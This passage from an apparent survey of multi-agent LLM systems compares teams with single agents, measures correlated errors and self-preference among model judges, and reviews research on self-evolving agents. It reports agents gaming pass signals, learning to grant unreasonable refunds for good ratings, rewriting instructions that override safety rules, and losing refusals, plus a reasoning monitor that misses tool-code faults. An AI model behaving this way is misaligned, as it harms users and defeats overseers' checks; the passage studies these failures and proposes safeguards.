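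The martingale result requires that the other agents' average belief in the correct answer equal the agent's own. This is reasonable for copies of one model, but not for a weak agent reading a stronger agent's output. Choi and colleagues prove a related result for mixed teams, but it concerns the group as a whole, not each agent.

The more important assumption is that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them. In the rolling circle problem, if a critic's explanation of the extra turn persuades agents more than the argument for 3 does, the average belief in 4 will rise. The mathematics gives good arguments no such advantage. This seems a fair description of these small models on these benchmarks, because Choi and colleagues found that the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round.

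They then tried to give correct answers an advantage. In one version, agents kept any answer that matched the majority. In another, each agent had a 30% chance of adopting the majority's answer. After five rounds on Qwen2.5-7B, the two versions scored 75.2% and 75.8%, better than ordinary debate but below the initial vote. A version that locked in every correct answer, which is impossible without already knowing the answers, scored 82.9%. As with MADC, agreement only partly substituted for knowing which answer was right.

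Giving the agents different roles changed the results only slightly. On GSM8K, a team that included a mathematician, a lawyer and an economist scored 93.7% by voting and at most 89.0% by debating. On medical questions, a team that included a doctor and a psychologist scored 82.4% by voting and at most 84.2% by debating. Debate may help when roles fit the subject, but a gain of under two points from one of several debate formats is weak evidence.

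### Which tasks benefit from a team

Questions with short answers may be a poor test of teams whose members search, use tools and divide work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, studied six benchmarks that require many steps. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- **Independent:** agents work alone, and an aggregator joins their outputs.
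- **Centralised:** an orchestrator assigns work and checks the results.
- **Decentralised:** all the agents exchange messages.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator assigns work, and agents can also message one another.

With up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, this gave 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark. The models ranged from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table gives average scores across the models and the change relative to the single agent.

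| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Change | Worst team's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 34.9% | 63.1%, centralised | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7%, decentralised | +9.2% | −35% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4%, decentralised | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 34.4% | 35.0%, independent | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | 51.1%, hybrid | −2.1% | −14.9% |
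| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6%, hybrid | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The average change across all the teams was −0.3%, but it varied widely between tasks. In Finance Agent, one agent can read company filings while another studies the news and a third looks at the effect on operations. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the last. A single agent can make a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting it. A team might give one agent the recipe and another the inventory, although the agent doing the crafting can immediately access both.

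Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents helped less when the single agent already did well. In their statistical model, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 · P

where P is the single agent's accuracy, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect reaches zero at P = 0.17, which they convert to an accuracy of about 45%. A designer could use this as a rough rule and try a team only on tasks where a single agent scores lower.

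The threshold is much less precise than it sounds, because the 95% confidence interval for the first number, 0.040, runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the second number were exact, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below average to 0.66 above it. Two benchmarks are also exceptions to the threshold. On WorkBench, the decentralised team improved on a single agent that scored 62.9%, and on Terminal-Bench, no team gained much over a single agent that scored 34.4%.

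The full statistical model predicts the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations held back from training. These came from the same six benchmarks, so the result doesn't show how well the model would work on a new kind of task. The full model explains 37.3% of the variation in scores, barely more than the 36.0% explained by a simpler version that uses only the language model's strength, the number of tools and the number of agents.

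The tests capped the single agent and each team at the same total number of steps. The teams still had overheads of 1.6 to 6.2 times the single agent's token budget, so an overall shortage of tokens doesn't explain their losses. The independent team's poor results aren't evidence against voting, because its aggregator joined the outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.

Stronger models did better in every arrangement, but as a model improves, a team stops helping on more tasks. *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) provides an example, in which LLMs wrote formal system models from written requirements. A team that checked and repaired its output raised the share of valid results from 50% to 100% with DeepSeek-V4 and from 0% to 80% with Qwen3-max. Sonnet 4.6 alone produced valid results every time, so a team had nothing to repair. Each condition had only ten runs, but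 chance is unlikely to explain gains as large as those for DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3-max. The team's effect on the accuracy of the content varied by model and was sometimes slightly negative.

### Equal thinking tokens

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and multi-agent teams the same number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses for intermediate reasoning. Prompts and final answers did not count, so a team's members could read each other's messages without using up thinking tokens. Single agents still matched or beat teams on questions that require combining several facts.

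Their explanation uses the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. If X is the full context, M is a message based on it and Y is the correct answer, then

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; X)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises, so passing messages can only lose information.

*PACE* (2026), published in November, pools many such comparisons. The average results for teams were:

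| Single-agent baseline | Comparisons | Team's average difference | Share in which the team was ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 358 | −0.032 | 37% |
| Several sampled answers | 360 | −0.051 | 24% |
| Equal thinking tokens or steps | 114 | −0.012 | – |

The comparisons are not independent, since one study supplies 180 of the 358 in the first row. Giving each study equal weight reduces that row's difference to −0.010, so the pooled data don't show that teams usually do much worse than a single answer. But on these data, designers can't assume that a team will beat a single answer, and several sampled answers are a harder baseline to beat.

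The comparison also depends on how much thinking the agents are allowed. In Tran and Kiela's results, teams were 0.077 ahead with 100 thinking tokens, when single agents often ran out of tokens before finishing their reasoning. Single agents led from 500 tokens upwards, and by 0.023 to 0.035 with 1,000 to 10,000 tokens. A team can therefore look better only because the test cuts the single agent off too early. *PACE* recommends finding a single agent's best performance across different budgets before crediting any team, and if a verifier such as program tests is used, giving it to both sides.

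### The case for dividing the work

The argument from information theory concerns what a context contains, which can be more than a model uses. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models an agent as more likely to make a mistake as its context grows. Dividing the work gives each agent a short context, but each handoff can introduce an error.

Suppose an agent with a short context fails on 1% of steps, and its failure rate rises towards 3% as the context grows. If each agent performs one step and a handoff adds 1.5 percentage points to the risk of failure, dividing the work eventually reduces failures, because a long context adds 2 points. If a handoff adds 2.5 points, giving every step to a new agent never helps. Handing over less often might still help, since a single handoff would let the new agent avoid the longer context for many steps.

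This explains how both sides can be right. A graduate-level science question may fit easily in one context, so using a team adds handoffs for little gain. For very long tasks, the paper cites an experiment that completed a million steps without an error by dividing them into single-step subtasks. A designer would still have to measure both failure rates, because the model doesn't give their values.

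Guo and colleagues make a related argument for FlowRight. They accept that teams often add little on common benchmarks, but say this is because a single agent can already handle the questions. They therefore made existing datasets harder, partly by combining several questions into one task, and gave each single agent the same computing budget as the team it was compared with.

| Model (2026) | Single agent with tools and skills | Untrained team |
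|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 20.70% | 32.09% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30.75% | 47.50% |

The team's lead grew from 11.4 points with the smaller model to 16.8 with the larger one, so in this case a stronger model did not make the team less useful. A team of 4B models also did slightly better than a single 9B agent. These are some of the strongest results in favor of teams when computation is equal. But a bundle of separate questions is easy to divide, like the Finance Agent tasks, so the results may not extend to work where each step depends on the last. The comparison is also between a team and a single agent, which leaves untested whether a team designed for each task does better than a good fixed team.

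Mixed teams have a stronger case in principle, because one model can't reproduce a team that includes a model with different abilities. The evidence that they do better is still limited. Xu and colleagues had AFlow design workflows that combined GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, both from 2024. The mixed workflows beat the best single-model workflow on MATH (55.7 against 55.6) and HotpotQA (75.1 against 74.7), tied on GSM8K, and trailed by 2.0 to 5.1 points on the other three benchmarks. Xu and colleagues point out that AFlow may not have found the best mixed design, and that a better one might send simple work to a cheap model and difficult work to a strong one.

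Agents can be worth separating for security as well as accuracy. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that teams are easiest to justify when their members differ in more than their prompts, for example in their models, permissions, sensors or owners. Suppose one agent reads web pages that may contain malicious instructions, and another can send email. Keeping them apart limits what a malicious page can do, provided that the second agent doesn't simply obey the first. A single agent that plays both roles in one conversation could read malicious instructions and act on them by sending email, even if it answers benchmark questions equally well.

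## When the signal behind an adaptation can be trusted

A system that changes a role, a prompt or a team needs evidence that the change helps. During development, researchers can compare the system's answers with known correct ones. Once users start asking new questions, the system usually has to rely on a substitute for those correct answers, and the substitute may be wrong.

| Signal | What it can detect | What it can miss | Example |
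|---|---|---|---|
| Executable tests | Code that crashes or fails a tested case | Untested cases and harmful behaviour | MetaGen on programming tasks |
| Answer agreement | Isolated or unstable mistakes | Mistakes that most agents share | SAGE, MADC |
| Peer scores | Errors that a reviewer can recognise | Errors that the reviewer shares, and its bias towards its own answers | Meta-Debate |
| Trained reward | Behaviour that scored well in training | Anything the reward leaves out, and new kinds of question | MasRouter, Multi-Agent Evolve |
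| Past success | Roles that often work on similar tasks | Luck, false passes and changes in the tasks | Symphony-Coord, MetaGen's role cache |

Executable tests are usually the strongest of the five signals, because the result of running a program doesn't depend on a model's opinion. Past success adds no new evidence, because it is a record of another signal's earlier results, including its mistakes. If a system once wrongly accepted 3 as the answer to the rolling circle problem because most agents gave it, the roles in that team now have a better record than they should.

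### When agents agree on a wrong answer

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how often agreement is misleading. Participants in a graduate computer science course asked models from the GPT-4.1 family (2025) questions and sampled 50 answers to each question. The table gives results on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Wrong answers among these |
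|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, chain of thought | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model, but almost half of its consistent answers were wrong. Its most common answer to a question was right 48% of the time. A system that accepted every answer with 80% agreement would have accepted about 83% of GPT-4.1's correct answers and 71% of its wrong ones, which hardly separates the two.

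Agreement still correlated with correctness in every comparison, and more strongly on AIME, a mathematics competition. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so two wrong attempts are less likely to match by chance than on a question with four options.

Asking different models adds less information than the number of models suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it. The panel included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, k judges provide as much information as

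n = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

independent ones. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, n is about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6. For three judges, the usual size of a debate team, it would be about 1.7.

When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. The panel scored 72.0% on the main dataset, against 71.8% for the best single judge, and it did worse than the best judge on two other datasets. The correct label was the most common choice among 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the errors may be defensible readings. But the panel was also worth only two independent votes on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two answers.

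In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. Using better models may not remove these shared errors, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

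Two factors determine how often a pair of models accepts the same false claim: how often each model is wrong, and how far their errors coincide. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express this as

F = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims:

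| Change | Error rate of each model | ρ | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| Correlated errors | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| More diverse models | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| More accurate models | 15% | 0.36 | 6.8% |

In this example, making the models more accurate helps more than making them more different. The two positive values of ρ come from the study's tests of 15 open models, which used a simple classifier to read each model's judgement from its internal activations. Mixing model families is not a reliable safeguard against shared mistakes. Choosing two models from different families instead of the same one lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

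Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no correct answers. It presents each model with a claim and its opposite, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and if two models each accept both, they share an error. In text answers, the check found 30–78% of the false agreements after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes. The check can't find a consistent mistake. For example, a model that forgets the extra turn in the rolling circle problem will accept 3 and reject 4, without contradicting itself.

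### How model judges treat their own answers

Peer scores have another weakness, which is that models tend to prefer their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight 2026 models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers, without being told which model wrote which. For every answer, the researchers calculated

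D = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

A lower rank is better, so D is positive if a model ranks its own answer better than the other models do. This is fairer than counting how often a model prefers its own answer, since that answer may be the best.

All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. Part of that figure arises because each judge, in raising its own answer, pushes the others' answers down. If all eight were equally biased, each would rank its own answer about 1.07 places higher than an unbiased judge would.

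| Judge | D, in places | Own score minus other judges' average, on a five-point scale | Share of rival answers ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above almost every rival, but the panel also ranked it first, so only about one place in its self-ranking looks like bias. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than other judges did, but ranked them above most rivals. A designer who looked only at the scores would conclude that Terra was biased against itself.

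Hiding the models' names doesn't solve the problem. On 200 of the questions, the bias was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown. The bias doesn't depend on the scoring criteria either, since it was 1.26 places on 100 questions when the judges had no criteria. Ansari and colleagues suggest that models respond to familiar style, formatting or reasoning. A model may also repeat the mistaken belief that produced its answer.

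The study can't establish which judges were right, because its review by doctors is incomplete. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) raises the related objection that judges make more mistakes on hard questions, and some of these mistakes can look like self-preference. The paper therefore compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers an equally wrong answer from a similar model. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) instead uses three other models as stand-ins for a correct judge, but they may make the same errors as the judge being tested.

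Bias and shared error both harm a system that assigns roles by peer score. Meta-Debate averages the scores that all candidates give a proposal, including the score from the candidate that wrote it. With three models, a candidate that scores its own proposal one point too high raises its average by a third of a point, which can decide a close contest. Designers could exclude self-scores, but this would not remove any preference for models from the same family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies that preference separately, using judges that never score their own answers. Excluding self-scores would achieve little in a homogeneous team, because every reviewer runs on the same backbone as the author.

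### How many stored roles come from wrong answers

A false pass matters more when a system stores the roles that produced it. MetaGen, for example, saves roles in its cache only after a run passes its checks. Let q be the share of runs that are correct, s the share of correct runs that pass, and f the share of wrong runs that pass. If every passing run stores the same number of roles, the share of stored roles that come from wrong runs is

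w = f(1 − q) / [sq + f(1 − q)]

Suppose the checks accept 95% of correct runs and 30% of wrong ones. If 80% of runs are correct, 76% of all runs are correct and pass, while 6% are wrong and pass. The share of stored roles from wrong runs is then 6/82, or about 7%. The same checks do much worse on harder tasks:

| Correct runs | Stored roles from wrong runs |
|---|---|
| 80% | 7% |
| 60% | 17% |
| 40% | 32% |
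| 20% | 56% |

Storage is therefore least reliable on hard tasks, where a good stored role would be most useful. If only 40% of runs are correct, the checks could accept no more than about 3% of wrong runs to keep the share of stored roles that come from wrong runs at 5%.

The agreement Ding measured is much weaker than the checks in this example. If a system stored roles whenever GPT-4.1 reached 80% agreement on GPQA, 48% of those roles would come from wrong answers.

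A second check helps much only if it makes different mistakes from the first. With 40% of runs correct, an independent check with the same acceptance rates as the first would lower the share of roles from wrong runs from 32% to 13%. If the second check accepted 80% of the wrong runs that had passed the first, the share would still be 29%.

These figures count roles by where they came from. They don't measure quality, since a wrong run can contain a useful role and a correct run can contain one that did nothing. A system that treats every stored role as a success doesn't check which ones helped.

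### How a system can game its pass signal

A system games a pass signal when it earns a pass without doing the work the signal is meant to check. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because a system that keeps whichever prompts score highest will also keep prompts that score well by exploiting a weakness in the scoring.

Peer scores may also reward length. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, doubling an answer's length was associated with an improvement of 1.31 places out of eight. Some longer answers may have been better, but the paper also describes earlier research in which long answers kept their high scores even when paired with unrelated questions. If peer scores decide which role prompts are kept, a prompt that tells the model to write more could be selected without making any answer more accurate.

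Agents can learn similar shortcuts from past success. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave models records of earlier actions and their ratings, followed by a new request. The 40 cases covered sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one, a medical agent that had earned good ratings by reassuring users and suggesting deep breathing gave the same advice to a user with a gunshot wound.

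Leading 2025 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the highly rated action in more than 60% of cases, even though it went against the interests of the user or the business. GPT-5 did so least often and Gemini 2.5 Pro most often. None did so without the records. The researchers built the cases to make this choice tempting, so the rates don't estimate how often it would happen in ordinary use.

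The change can also be sudden. In a simulation of 100 customer service conversations, an agent running on Qwen2.5-72B behaved steadily until about round 60, then became much less safe, so a safety test at round 50 would have given no warning. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, which led it to associate refunds with good ratings.

### Safety loss in agents that change themselves

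Even an accurate signal can favour a harmful change if it measures only part of what matters. Shao and colleagues call it "misevolution" when an agent's changes to itself have unintended and undesirable results. They tested changes to a model's weights, memory, tools and workflow.

The workflow test used AFlow to improve a programming system on HumanEval for 20 rounds, with Qwen2.5-72B as the backbone. The system refused 36.3% of requests to write malicious software before the changes and 5.6% afterwards. The new workflow, which wrote three solutions and selected one, looked harmless, but its selection step favoured detailed solutions, which were sometimes more harmful.

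Repeated attempts may explain most of the drop in refusals. If each attempt refuses independently with probability 0.363, all three refuse with probability 0.363³, or about 4.8%. A system that prefers any solution to a refusal would therefore refuse at close to the 5.6% rate the researchers measured. Other systems that select the most complete of several answers could have the same problem, even if none of their role prompts mentions safety.

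Memory had a similar effect. After an agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B summarised strategies from ordinary software repairs and added them to its context, its refusal rate for malicious programming requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether the cause was the content of such memories or just the longer prompt. Their agents stored experience from harmless web tasks and then received harmful ones. In a control, the researchers replaced the stored experience with extra system instructions of the same length. The table shows how often agents carried out the harmful tasks in BrowserART, a browser safety benchmark.

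| Model | Before | With stored experience | With extra instructions of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |

The extra instructions had almost no effect, which is good evidence that the stored experience caused the change. Most of that experience described how to complete tasks, and almost none of it gave a reason to refuse one. When Zhao and colleagues added examples of refusals, agents became safer but completed fewer harmless tasks.

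Training can weaken refusals too. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026), three models trained themselves for 500 steps with each of two methods. Their refusal rates fell from 96–99% to about 70–75%, with most of the drop in the first 200 steps.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to rewriting a role prompt. It tested personal assistants that worked with a fictional user's emails, calendar and finances, and ran them on Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Each assistant could change its instructions, memory procedures or tools during a series of ordinary tasks. The researchers then stopped further changes and compared each one on new tasks with an assistant that had never changed.

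The changed assistants completed 47.2% of the new tasks, and the unchanged ones 35.7%. The changed assistants also broke a safety rule on 43.9% of tasks, while the unchanged ones broke none. That zero is partly due to the researchers searching for tasks that the unchanged assistant handled safely. Across all the candidate tasks, the failure rates were 32.2% with changes and 24.2% without. This 8-point gap is a better guide to the effect, although the search was also designed to provoke failures. Kimi K2.5 judged all the results, including its own.

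Changes to instructions led to failures on 38.8% of the selected tasks, and changes to tools led to failures on 55.8%. In many of the instruction failures, a new rule containing words such as "always" or "all future" overrode a safety rule at the start of the prompt. In one tool failure, an assistant had written a tool that removed private information only on request instead of by default.

None of these experiments tested MetaGen or SAGE, so they don't establish that either system becomes less safe. But they show that harmless tasks and accurate scores don't rule out a loss of safety.

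Several repairs helped, but none solved the problem:

- Shao and colleagues told the memory-based programming agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules. Refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.
- They added a safety instruction to the AFlow selection step, which raised refusals from 5.6% to 13.1%.
- Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught 90.0% of harmful outputs after changes to instructions but only 54.8% after changes to tools, since the fault could lie in the tool's code and never appear in the reasoning.

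### Who is responsible for an unreviewed prompt

An organisation can ask why a role prompt contains a particular instruction and who approved it if a person wrote the prompt, but there may be nobody to ask when a system writes a new one for each question. In the refund example, nobody told the agent to trade refunds for good ratings.

People still choose the backbone, the pass signal, the agent's permissions and whether a new prompt can run without review. It is reasonable to hold the organisation responsible for these choices, because they determine which prompts the system can produce and how much damage a bad one can do. Otherwise, the organisation could easily excuse a bad prompt by saying that the system wrote it.

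Records make this responsibility easier to meet. Shao and colleagues could trace the sudden change in the customer service agent to one refund because they had logs of its conversations. Wang and colleagues designed MetaGen to log generated roles, the agents it selects, changes to the links and the feedback behind each change. To reproduce a failure, an organisation would also need to record the exact prompt and model version.

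A log alone isn't enough to identify the cause of a failure. Das and colleagues linked failures to an assistant's changes as a whole, but pointed out that attributing them to one change would require comparing the assistant with another that differs only in that change. Reversible records make this comparison possible. The research on tracing failures to a role found that asking a model to identify the cause from the log is less reliable.

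Nobody can review every prompt in a system that writes thousands a day. A reasonable compromise is to let new prompts run once on low-risk tasks and require a person to approve any prompt before the system stores it. Users can already do this kind of review with Claude Code's saved workflows. The studies above don't test how many bad prompts reviewers would catch.

### Tests to run before trusting an adaptation

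The failures above suggest six safeguards. Some have experimental support, while others are only reasonable proposals.

| Safeguard | What it guards against | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed default | Adapting when it doesn't help | Tested in PRISM |
| Held-out questions | Fitting the questions used to choose the prompt | Tested in several systems |
| Random-assignment control | Crediting the choice for gains from extra attempts or instructions | Tested in SAGE, ACE and MasRouter |
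| Repeated runs | Mistaking luck for improvement | Used in several studies |
| Logged and reversible changes | Keeping a harmful change | Logging in use, full rollback mostly a proposal |
| Fixed limits on permissions | A rewritten role gaining new powers | Proposal |

The system should have a fixed default, which can be a tested role prompt, a fixed team or a single agent. It should depart from that default only when its selector is accurate enough to pass the break-even point. PRISM outperforms using expert behaviour every time, which supports this approach.

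**Held-out questions.** A system that tries many prompts will find some that look good by chance. Suppose each of 20 prompts gives a correct answer half the time, and each is tested on 100 questions with independent results. The best of them will score about 59% on average. Testing it on new questions would show that the 9-point gain was luck. The new questions should include other kinds of task, since a router such as EvolveRouter's may transfer poorly to them.

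Tests should also include harmful requests, run before and after each change. The AFlow workflow that stopped refusing them would have passed a test of programming ability. In their survey, Zong and colleagues warn that higher task success can hide exploitation of the evaluator. They propose, but did not test, adding a held-out evaluator that is not used to choose the changes.

A random-assignment control should use the same roles and number of calls, and change only how the system chooses. In SAGE, choosing the donor at random kept about a quarter of the gain from rewriting. The MetaGen experiments include a different control, a team with random links. It averaged 88.4% on five benchmarks, compared with 86.0% for a chain, 85.5% for a star, 77.5% for a tree, 89.1% for linking every agent and 95.1% for MetaGen. This control doesn't test whether MetaGen's generated roles suited the questions.

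The main results for MetaGen and SAGE are averages over three runs. Repeating runs reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't correct a mistake the model makes every time. In Ding's study, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of the GPQA questions for every participant who tested it on them, and more runs would only have made those answers look more certain.

**Logged and reversible changes.** EvolveRouter undoes a router update if the validation score falls too far. Zong and colleagues propose a broader version, with rollback to verified states and points where a person can intervene. If a system changes only prompts or memory, restoring the old text restores the model's old instructions. Repairing changed weights is harder. Shao and colleagues gave a self-trained model extra safety training, which raised its rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, so developers should keep the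 original weights. Rollback can't undo a refund or an email that an agent has already sent.

**Fixed limits on permissions.** A safety rule in a prompt is a weak limit if the agent can rewrite the prompt or add a rule that overrides it. The software around the agent should therefore enforce limits on which tools, files and accounts each role can use. The system should not be able to change these limits, its own pass signal or its logs. For new tools, Shao and colleagues suggest scanning the code before storing it and checking it again before each use in a new setting, but they have not tested this. The experiments above also do not measure how much harm fixed permissions would prevent. Fixed permissions would not stop a role from giving bad advice, but a role without access to payments could not issue a refund, whatever its prompt.
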